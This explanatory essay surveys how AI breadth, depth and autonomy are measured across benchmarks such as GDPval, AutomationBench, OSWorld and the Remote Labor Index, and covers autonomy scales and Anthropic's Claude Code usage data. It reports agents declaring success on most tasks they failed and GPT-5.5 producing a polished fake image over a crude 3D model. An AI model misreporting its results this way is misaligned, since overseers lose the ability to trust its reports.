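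One group of 55 tasks has a single task from each field, which makes it the closest of these tests to a direct count of breadth. Codex with GPT-5.5 got full credit on 23% of them. This is a loose estimate of breadth, since one task can't represent a whole profession. Averaged across harnesses, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both earned roughly 55% to 85% of the credit in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers train their models much more on work that resembles coding than on specialized professional work.

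*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) covers a smaller range of work in more detail. It comes from Zapier, whose software connects business applications, and has at least 1,200 tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Shepard and Salimans used AI models to help write the tasks, based on patterns in what Zapier's customers try to automate. In one task, two meetings overlap. The agent must find the company's policy on which meeting has priority, mark the other as rescheduled and tell the team.

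The agent works in simulated versions of 47 applications and has to discover how to operate them. A script then checks whether the right information ended up in the right places, with no partial credit. In April 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the highest score at 9.9%, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.6%. Those scores predate Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has also changed since then. *AssetForge* (2026) used version 1.0.6 and only the 600 public tasks, while the April leaderboard used private tasks that Shepard and Salimans had made harder, so their results are not directly comparable.

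The two leading models had nearly the same score but mostly solved different tasks. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. Together they solved about 17% of all the tasks, so a company would get noticeably more breadth from using both models than from either alone, provided it knew in advance which model to use for each task. Some of the difference may be luck, since a model can solve different tasks from one run to the next even when its total stays steady.

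AI models can do some office work despite these low scores. Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models found them too easy, by adding irrelevant records, misleading names and policies that override one another. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 97%. The gap between 97% and 9.9% again shows how much a claim about breadth depends on the difficulty of the examples.

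### Work the benchmarks leave out

All three benchmarks leave out physical work, so a perfect score on any of them would not show whether a system could repair a boiler or care for a patient.

These benchmarks also leave out most work with other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring and other projects that require contact with a client, as well as team jobs such as project management. They note that an AI with a 100% automation rate might still do worse than people at the excluded work. In AutomationBench, the agent gets one instruction and then works alone until it finishes. It can't ask a colleague what an ambiguous request means, which is often the sensible thing to do.

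This limits what the results show about whole occupations. In one RLI project, the agent had to produce a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom from a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. Somebody had already visited the building, measured the room and found out what the client wanted, so even an agent that did the project perfectly would have done only part of a designer's job.

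Adding some of the missing work would probably raise AI scores. The RLI has no back-end software development (the parts of a program that users don't see), because evaluators could not easily judge it on the project's website. Coding is one of the things current agents do best. The RLI therefore probably understates how much of this freelance work AI can do, though it also leaves out other work that is probably harder for AI.

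Covering more fields would help with some of these gaps. Sun and colleagues matched 16 earlier benchmarks to their own list of 55 fields and found 13 fields that none of the benchmarks covered. SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repairs, covered five fields, and GDPval, a test based on the work of industry experts, covered 16. The comparison favors *Agents' Last Exam*, which covers all 55 because Sun and colleagues built it around the list. They also used an AI model to help match the other benchmarks. Still, the comparison shows that some widely cited scores describe few kinds of work.

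### Whether easy checking exaggerates breadth

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* compares tracking AI progress to searching under a streetlight, because researchers mostly track the work that benchmarks can easily measure. If AI is also better at that work, benchmark scores make it look more broadly capable than it is. This is plausible because developers can train a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the successful attempts, which is much easier when a computer can recognize success.

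Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, has ranked kinds of work by how easy the results are to verify. If ease of verification explains where AI does well, scores should fall as results get harder to verify. The table compares two models on three benchmarks, with the easiest work to verify at the top.

| Benchmark | Who or what checks the work | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Scripts | 82% | Not given |
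| *Agents' Last Exam* | Mostly scripts | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | People | 6.3% | 15.8% |

The scores do fall, but the comparison is weak evidence because the tasks differ in much more than ease of checking. Scripts also grade most of *Agents' Last Exam*, yet GPT-5.5 does far worse there than on Terminal-Bench, probably because the tasks are long and require specialist knowledge. Fable 5 scores only about six points higher on *Agents' Last Exam* than on RLI, and the best AutomationBench score is lower than both, even though scripts can check every AutomationBench task.

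A cleaner test keeps the work the same and changes only the checker. The Center for AI Safety did this when it built an AI judge for the RLI. Its researchers adjusted the judge until it matched human evaluators on earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%, and then used it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the model in the right software, which AI judges still do badly.

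So automated checking can overstate what a system can do by two or three times, at least with this judge. It can also understate it. AutomationBench's scripts look for exact text, so an agent could fail for wording a message differently even if a manager would have been satisfied with it.

The RLI's first successes are evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Scripts can't easily judge a logo or a sound effect, but those were among the few things AI already did to a professional standard in 2025. Many of the failures were in architecture, game development and web development, where agents could not check their own work properly. An agent can make a passable logo without testing it, but a game or a building plan has many parts that must work together. The agent's ability to check its work may therefore matter as much as the examiner's. In AutomationBench, Opus 4.7 declared success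 in 72% of its failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91%.

It is therefore risky to assume that a system that does well on easily checked work can also do work nobody has tested. Epoch AI suggests choosing tasks that people regularly do in their jobs, having someone judge how well AI does them, and repeating this as models improve. These judgments would be less rigorous than scoring by a script, but they could cover work that current benchmarks leave out.

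## Depth: how well a system performs against human experts

A system's depth at a task is its rank within a stated group of people who have done the same task, such as "better than 84% of working accountants." A score of 80 out of 100 is not a measure of depth because it doesn't compare the system with people.

### One score, three ranks

Suppose a system scores 80 out of 100 on a tax accounting test, and three groups of people take the same test. All the numbers are invented, and each group's scores follow a bell curve.

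| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Percentile of a score of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30 | 15 | Above the 99.9th |
| Working accountants | 70 | 10 | 84th |
| Senior tax specialists | 88 | 5 | 5th |

If a group's scores follow a bell curve, a system's percentile depends on how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. The system scored (80 − 70) / 10 = 1 standard deviation above the average for working accountants, which puts it at about the 84th percentile.

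All three ranks are correct, but they compare the system with different groups of people. A small firm that wants its ordinary tax returns done should look at the rank among working accountants. A multinational in a dispute with the tax authorities would normally hire a senior specialist, and about 95% of senior specialists would beat the system. The rank among all adults helps neither company, since neither would hire from the general population. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their percentile levels only on people who have the skill.

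The gap between experts and non-experts can be large on real tests too. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also gives human results for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. Experts with PhDs get 65% right, while skilled people without the relevant expertise get 34%, even with web access. A model that scored 50% would be well above the non-experts' average but well below the experts'.

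### What makes a human baseline sound

A system's rank depends as much on the people it is compared with as on the system itself, so testers should report who those people were and what incentives, time and tools they had.

The choice of comparison group matters most when the group has a vague name such as "experts". OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compares AI with professionals who have at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. *GDPval* also required résumés with a history of promotion and recognition, a video interview and a background check. A system that matches these professionals is probably better than the typical worker in the same job.

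People paid a flat fee for a tedious test may rush through it, which lowers the human baseline and makes the AI look better by comparison. Paying more for correct answers helps. Unequal time or tools can also bias the comparison. An accountant with an hour and no spreadsheet is at a disadvantage against a system with a day and a full set of software, as is a system without web access against a person who has it.

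Some published human figures show that people can do the tasks and roughly how long they need, but aren't baselines because they don't show where a system would rank among those people. For example, two people completed each task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, to make sure the task was possible, and the paper reports that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

### When a system beats everyone tested

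Once a system outscores every person in the sample, percentiles can't show further improvement, because a much better system gets the same top rank.

A system that beats every specialist in a small sample may still be worse than a significant share of all specialists. If a share p of all specialists could beat the system, the chance that it would beat 30 chosen at random is (1 − p)³⁰. For p = 10% this is about 4%, so if the system beats all 30, it is unlikely that as many as one specialist in ten is better. For p = 5% it is 21%, which is too high to rule out that one in twenty is better. Testers would need to see the system beat about 300 randomly chosen specialists to be similarly confident that fewer than 1% are better.

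One solution is to measure efficiency instead. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Efficiency can still distinguish between two systems that both finish every game. Another solution is to compare systems with each other instead of with people, as has happened with GDPval.

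### GDPval: professional work judged blind

Patwardhan and colleagues selected occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, keeping only those where at least 60% of the work is digital. The final list has 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

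Professionals then wrote tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, and the headline results come from a public set of 220, which take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

Other professionals from the same occupation grade the work. They see the request and two or more pieces of work, and rank them without being told which came from a person. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because the models' work had recognizable features. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

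Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first results, from 2025. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. The measure counts ties as successes, so a score of 50% doesn't show parity with experts, though people often treat it that way. If a fifth of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, a system as good as the professionals would score 60%. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and random disagreement of this kind pulls any score toward the middle.

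Work that loses to a professional's can still be useful. When a second group of experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. In 23% of cases they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

The paper also shows why a fairly deep system may save little time. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, who averaged 404 minutes. But someone has to check the result, which took 109 minutes on average, and redo the work if it isn't good enough. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the professional would redo the other 61%:

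4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times faster than doing the work unaided. The estimate probably understates GPT-5's benefit, because people can often fix a weak draft without starting again. But it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the benefit.

Scores rose quickly after that. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9% against professionals. By February 2026, Epoch AI considered OpenAI's GPT-5.2 level with industry experts.

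Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, in which models have web access and a command line. It rates them using Elo, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. The leaderboard already includes models from November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied.

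These ratings compare models with each other, so they do not measure depth in the sense used here. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600. Opus 5.5 is rated 266 points higher. On the usual Elo formula, it would win about 82% of comparisons with that model, but this figure can't be used to work out how often it would beat a lawyer or a nurse.

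### How much of the work is in the prompt

Dan Shipper argues in *Smuggled Intelligence* (Every, 2025) that GDPval's prompts already contain much of the expert's work. If he is right, a high score shows that a model can do a job after a professional has defined it.

In one task on Artificial Analysis' page, the model has to draw a stage plan for a touring band. The prompt lists every musician's equipment, explains who wants to hear whom through which speaker, places the drummer's speaker at "about the 10 o'clock position", and specifies the direction in which to number the speakers. Someone had already found out what the client wanted, as with the bathroom project in the Remote Labor Index.

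Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In one experiment, they rewrote the prompts to leave out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the task and how to format the result. The new prompts averaged 42% of the original length. GPT-5 did worse with them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

This partly supports Shipper's objection. The experiment tested one model, which is now old, and no people. A professional who had never met the band would also do worse with a shorter prompt. A fair test would give the short version to both a model and a professional new to the job, and let both ask questions.

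Missing context can't fully explain the gap between test scores and useful work. A writer at Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.5 to produce an article he had already written, and gave it the data, earlier articles as examples of style, and about forty comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small errors that he would have preferred to start again. Comparing it with his own work may have biased him, and much stronger models have appeared since. Still, the article fell short even though Opus 4.5 had more guidance than most GDPval prompts provide.

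### Partial credit and finished work

GDPval's graders compare whole pieces of work. Many other benchmarks award points for parts of a task, which can make the same system appear to perform much better against human experts.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks that involve ordinary desktop programs and websites. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's instructions, match receipts against a bank account, find an employee number in an old report, and notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes what the agent should claim. A script, sometimes with help from an AI judge, then checks the result against a list of requirements, with an average of about 27 per task.

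If a task's score s runs from 0 to 1, the two rules for combining scores across N tasks, as *RSIAgent* (2026) sets them out, are:

- **Partial credit:** 100 × (sum of all the scores) / N
- **Full completion:** 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

The best results for three leading models in XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) were:

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
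| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

On the same attempts, Opus 4.8 looks about halfway to mastery when partial credit counts and a fifth of the way when only finished tasks count. It finished about one task in five and earned an average of 43% of the credit on the rest. The scoring rule can also change how models rank. GPT-5.5 is very slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but clearly behind on finished tasks.

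Full completion measures depth better for most work. An employee who fills in the claim neatly but misses the email has submitted the wrong claim, and someone will have to send it back. Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress on tasks that almost every system fails, because it can distinguish an agent that nearly succeeded from one that did nothing. It can also matter to users who plan to finish the job themselves.

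Published scores under the same benchmark name often can't be compared. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% full completion and 53.3% partial credit for its largest model. Comparing that partial score with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would make the Qwen model look more than twice as good. The tests also vary. The results in the table come from the June 2026 release with all 108 tasks, while *RSIAgent* used only the 82 tasks in the August release that work offline.

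OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is the most striking score and the hardest to interpret, because AGI Society repeats it without stating the scoring rule. If the figure counts only fully completed tasks, Astra finishes about three and a half times as many as Opus 4.8 did, but if it includes partial credit, the improvement is 18 points.

### The hardest questions with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and the problems in Tier 4, its hardest level, are close to mathematical research. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. According to QbitAI, Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

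The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems, and Epoch AI's corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), has 43. The update fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. A model can't get credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, so the early scores may have been slightly low, but that cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points.

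Every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author already knows. GPT-6 Astra was also tested on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved two, or about 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. No human had solved any of the 68, so the low rate doesn't show that Astra is weak by human standards. The Tier 4 and Erdős results show that a system can answer nearly all the research-level questions in a benchmark and still fail on most of the questions mathematicians would like answered.

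Humanity's Last Exam is far broader, with 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, from mathematics and medicine to the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they created the exam because models had passed 90% on older tests of academic knowledge. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

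GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools. This score is hard to rank against human experts because none of them has studied a hundred subjects. A chemist might answer most of the questions in her own specialty and almost none of the others, for a total of a few percent. Astra could therefore outscore every individual on the whole exam and still lose to a specialist in each subject. To measure its depth, testers would have to compare it with chemists on chemistry and with historians on history.

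### Research judged by the people who did it

Exam questions are also set in advance, whereas a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could do this. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. They gave the agent each paper's main question and asked some of the original authors, who had spent months on that question, to grade its answer as they would a conference submission.

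The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and full web access. They did the engineering well, searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The researchers intervened three times: to fix a bug in the harness that the agents could not get past, to extend the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a rewrite because the papers were so hard to read.

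The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. One agent had to design a way of detecting when new data differs too much from the data a model has learned from. Within 14 hours it had considered six approaches and discarded them all on the basis of small experiments, though it had about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, which its grader called "a huge leap".

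The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They usually responded by adding caveats or claiming less rather than trying a new approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness to check whether their setup had caused the poor results. This agent found better data but made no original contribution, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

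The result calls for caution. Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The original authors also had months, while the agents had days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the scores weren't borderline, and the agents didn't use all the resources they had. The graders complained about poor choices of data and experiments, which more time would not necessarily have fixed.

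The study is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could do professional-level engineering but poor research within the same project. It is weaker evidence about today's best systems. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, and their experiments predate GPT-6 Astra.

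## Autonomy: how much supervision a system needs

In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the research agents worked for six days and the researchers stepped in only three times, but the graders rejected both papers. The agents would have needed far more help to do the job well. Whether they count as autonomous depends on which of at least four meanings of the word is used.

### Four things called autonomy

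- Ability: what a system can do to a stated standard without help.
- Permission: what it may do without asking someone first.
- Independence in use: how much people leave it alone in practice.
- Self-direction: whether it sets its own goals.

Suppose the small company from the accounting example tries two more products, one strong and one weak (the numbers are invented). The strong one would record 99% of invoices correctly by itself, but the owner has set it to ask for approval before every entry. The weak one records 70% correctly, and the owner never checks its work. In a month with 1,000 invoices, the owner approves 1,000 entries from the strong product and none from the weak one.

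The weak product would rank as more autonomous if we counted only approvals, and it does have more permission and more independence in use. But the strong product has more ability, since it would make about 10 mistakes a month without the approval step, while the weak one makes about 300. Neither has self-direction, because the owner chose the goal for both.

A system's permissions can also differ from how it is used. By March the owner may be clicking "approve" without reading the entries, so nobody is really supervising the strong product even though it still has to ask. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents that depend on approval.

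For tracking progress toward AGI, a system's ability to work without supervision matters more than its permission to do so, because the owner of an accounting product could turn off its approval setting in a minute without making it any better at accounting. This ability is also hard to observe outside a test, since records of real use mainly show what people let a system do.

### Six levels that depend on people's choices

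Engineers rated automation long before AI agents existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and cites the levels for self-driving cars as a later example. The table below lists Morris and colleagues' six autonomy levels, with performance levels from their main framework in the last column.

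| Level | Division of work | Example | Capability likely to make it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarizing documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
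| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does smaller parts | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant (not yet possible when they wrote) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. An AI system must be good at science to lead a laboratory's research successfully, but a laboratory with such a system can still decide to use it only for summarizing papers. Morris and colleagues note that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may want to drive themselves for pleasure, to teach a learner, to take a driving test, or because bad weather has made the sensors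 unreliable.

This explains why autonomy is not part of their definition of AGI. If it were, a system could stop being AGI when a customer switched on an approval step. The same problem arises for OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems", though counting only the autonomy a system is capable of might avoid it.

People can also give a system more autonomy than its abilities justify, as the owner did with the weak accounting product. The table lists the capabilities predicted to make each level work well, so we can infer little about an agent's capability from the fact that it runs at level 5. A general system may also warrant different levels for different tasks, because its abilities are uneven.

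Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if a system can tell when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues assume that even a level 5 AI knows when to consult people. An accounting system that stops to ask about a suspicious $50,000 invoice is doing its job well, but it would score worse on a simple count of interruptions.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. To show that capability doesn't determine the level, they imagine an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and gets the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

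| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on demand. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which topics to explore further. The user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over. |
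| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the data and the report's format. It needs the user only for things like passwords and final approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log or shut it down, but can't redirect it. |

The level names are easy to confuse with those of Morris and colleagues. In their older framework, the "consultant" is an AI that works only when asked, whereas here it is the user, and the agent is in charge. Their level 3, where a person and an AI work as equals, is closest to level 2 here.

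*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several scales that use other criteria. One is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, which is closer to a measure of ability because it depends mainly on how many tasks the agent can do without oversight. The OECD's simpler scale describes a system's permission to act. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a person approves, and at the third, it acts unless a person stops it. At the highest level, it acts with no human involvement.

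Feng and colleagues also propose a test called assisted evaluation. Testers choose a pass mark and run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it fails, they run it again with a user who only gives approvals and similar basic help, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass. If the pass mark is 90%, an agent that completes 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 93% with advice is at level 3. With a pass mark of 80%, it would be at level 4, so a claimed level means little unless the testers also report the pass mark.

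The test handles the two accounting products better than counting approvals does. With a pass mark of 90%, the weak product fails until someone helps it with the accounting. The strong product passes as soon as someone clicks "approve", which puts it at level 4. But without the approval setting, it would have passed alone and reached level 5. The test doesn't distinguish between an agent that fails the first round because it can't do the work and one that fails because it is waiting for permission. Testers who want to measure ability should switch off any approval steps they safely can, for example by using a simulated bank account.

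Limits on what an agent is permitted to do may also provide less safety than the levels suggest. Feng and colleagues describe a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent that needs a user's approval first. If approval takes one click, the two agents pose similar risks.

### What a system does when nobody is using it

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* comes closest to measuring self-direction. It scores a system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as forming goals, starting social contact and creating things unprompted. At level 1, a system only responds to requests. At level 2 it follows rules or schedules, at level 3 it adapts to its surroundings, and at level 4 it initiates actions based on its own internal state. A level 5 system would set its own purpose and override assigned tasks that conflicted with that purpose.

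Each dimension has two scores, one for when someone is using the system and one for when it is idle. To reach level 4 on the idle score, a system has to pass the Idle-Gap Test. Testers remove every prompt, schedule and outside event that could trigger the system, then see whether it still does anything. A program that posts a quotation every hour fails, because it stops when testers remove its timer.

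Samuel Presgraves, who created the scale, published these average scores in July 2026:

| System | In use | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Hermes, Manus and Claude Code are agents that do tasks for a user. They worked fairly independently during a task but showed almost no self-direction between tasks, when all their activity came from schedules.

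Airi's scores are much less convincing. Presgraves built Airi and was the only rater. He had used Airi for about eleven months, but he rated the other systems mostly from public documents. Airi also runs on a timer. Presgraves argues that the timer only gives it time to compute, and that what it then does comes from its internal state. He acknowledges that a rater who rejected this argument would cap the affected idle scores at 2. If all six of Airi's idle scores of 4 fell to 2, its average would be 2.14, not far above Hermes's.

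Siri also scores slightly higher than ChatGPT in use, although GPT-5.5 Pro is far better at most intellectual work. That isn't necessarily an error, because the scale measures a different quality. But it is a good reason not to treat self-direction as progress toward AGI. Most definitions of AGI don't require a system to choose its own purposes, and a company would not want its accounting software to abandon the tax return for a project of its own. (An agent that exceeds its instructions while pursuing an assigned goal has a reliability problem, which is a separate matter.)

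### How much people leave coding agents alone

Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise its products, mostly its coding agent, Claude Code. All the figures come from Anthropic itself, which sells the agents. Usage logs record how long Claude worked, but Claude itself classified many of the other results, such as whether a task succeeded. Privacy restrictions kept researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

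Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. It measures turns, which last from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Lower or earlier group | Higher or later group |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a 99.9th-percentile turn | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
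| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Turn length increased for only about one turn in a thousand. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because Claude Code had gained many new users. Turn length is also a poor measure of ability, since a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

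Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out. Another is that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate doesn't measure how long Claude would run, and Anthropic warns that it is not directly comparable with the turn lengths. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a later METR result as showing that Claude Mythos Preview could "work for" at least 16 hours, which is easy to misread as the model's running time.

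The conclusion is plausible, but neither reason supports it much. Turn length could have grown smoothly because users took on bigger projects or because the product improved. A user who won't leave an agent alone on a task it has a 50% chance of failing may be acting sensibly rather than underusing it.

The figures on approvals and interruptions seem to contradict each other, since experienced users do more of both. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. A count of interruptions alone would therefore make Claude look less autonomous with experienced users, even though they give it more freedom. Part of the difference may come from the default settings, which require approval for every action until the user changes them. Experienced users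 may also attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic found that when Claude paused on its own, it did so to offer a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to ask for passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Unclear instructions or restricted access, rather than a lack of ability, can explain many of these pauses. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which is desirable if the questions are good. Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary.

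The figures for Anthropic's own staff are the best evidence here that Claude's ability improved. Interventions fell by 39% while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If people had just stopped paying attention, success would probably not have risen. But the staff may have become better at using Claude, or changed the kind of work they gave it.

The study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, although Anthropic also could not see any checks that its customers made later. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test results more easily than in law or medicine.

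Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude classified each meaningful decision as planning (such as which approach to take) or execution (such as what code to write). People made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions for each prompt, and sometimes more than 100.

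The agent did more per prompt for people who knew their subject, taking about five actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. An accountant who can specify exactly which reconciliation rules a program must follow gives the agent more to do before it needs another instruction. The same system can therefore work more independently for one person than for another.

The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which nobody messages Claude while it works. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity, and it probably includes some of the most independent work. The data also predate the releases of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

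### Counting supervision

Lassiter and Bent give two formulas for human intervention:

- Intervention rate = (1/N) × Σ hᵢ
- Interventions per step = Σ Hᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

Here N is the number of tasks. For each task i, hᵢ is 1 if someone had to step in and 0 otherwise, Hᵢ is the number of times someone stepped in, and Tᵢ is the number of steps the agent took.

The share of tasks that need intervention and the number of interventions per step can rank systems differently. Suppose two agents each do 100 tasks of 50 steps. One needs a single intervention on each of 20 tasks, for an intervention rate of 20% and 0.004 interventions per step. The other needs 30 interventions on each of two tasks, for a rate of only 2% but 0.012 interventions per step. A manager who wants to leave an agent running overnight might prefer the second, since it usually finishes without help. Counting per step also makes inefficient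 agents look better. An agent that took twice as many steps to do the same work with the same help would appear twice as autonomous.

Neither formula shows how long an intervention takes. Clicking "approve" and spending an afternoon repairing a spreadsheet each count as one intervention. Minutes of human work per hour of work done would be more useful to an employer, if they include time spent writing instructions, answering questions, and reviewing and fixing the result.

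The "hour of work done" also needs a definition. On the GDPval figures given earlier, GPT-5's work needed about 16 minutes of review for each hour a professional would have worked, but about 24 hours of review for each hour GPT-5 ran. The professional's time is the better basis, because using the model's running time makes a faster model appear to need more supervision. If the professional also has to redo the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 lost, human work rises to about 53 minutes for each hour the professional would have worked.

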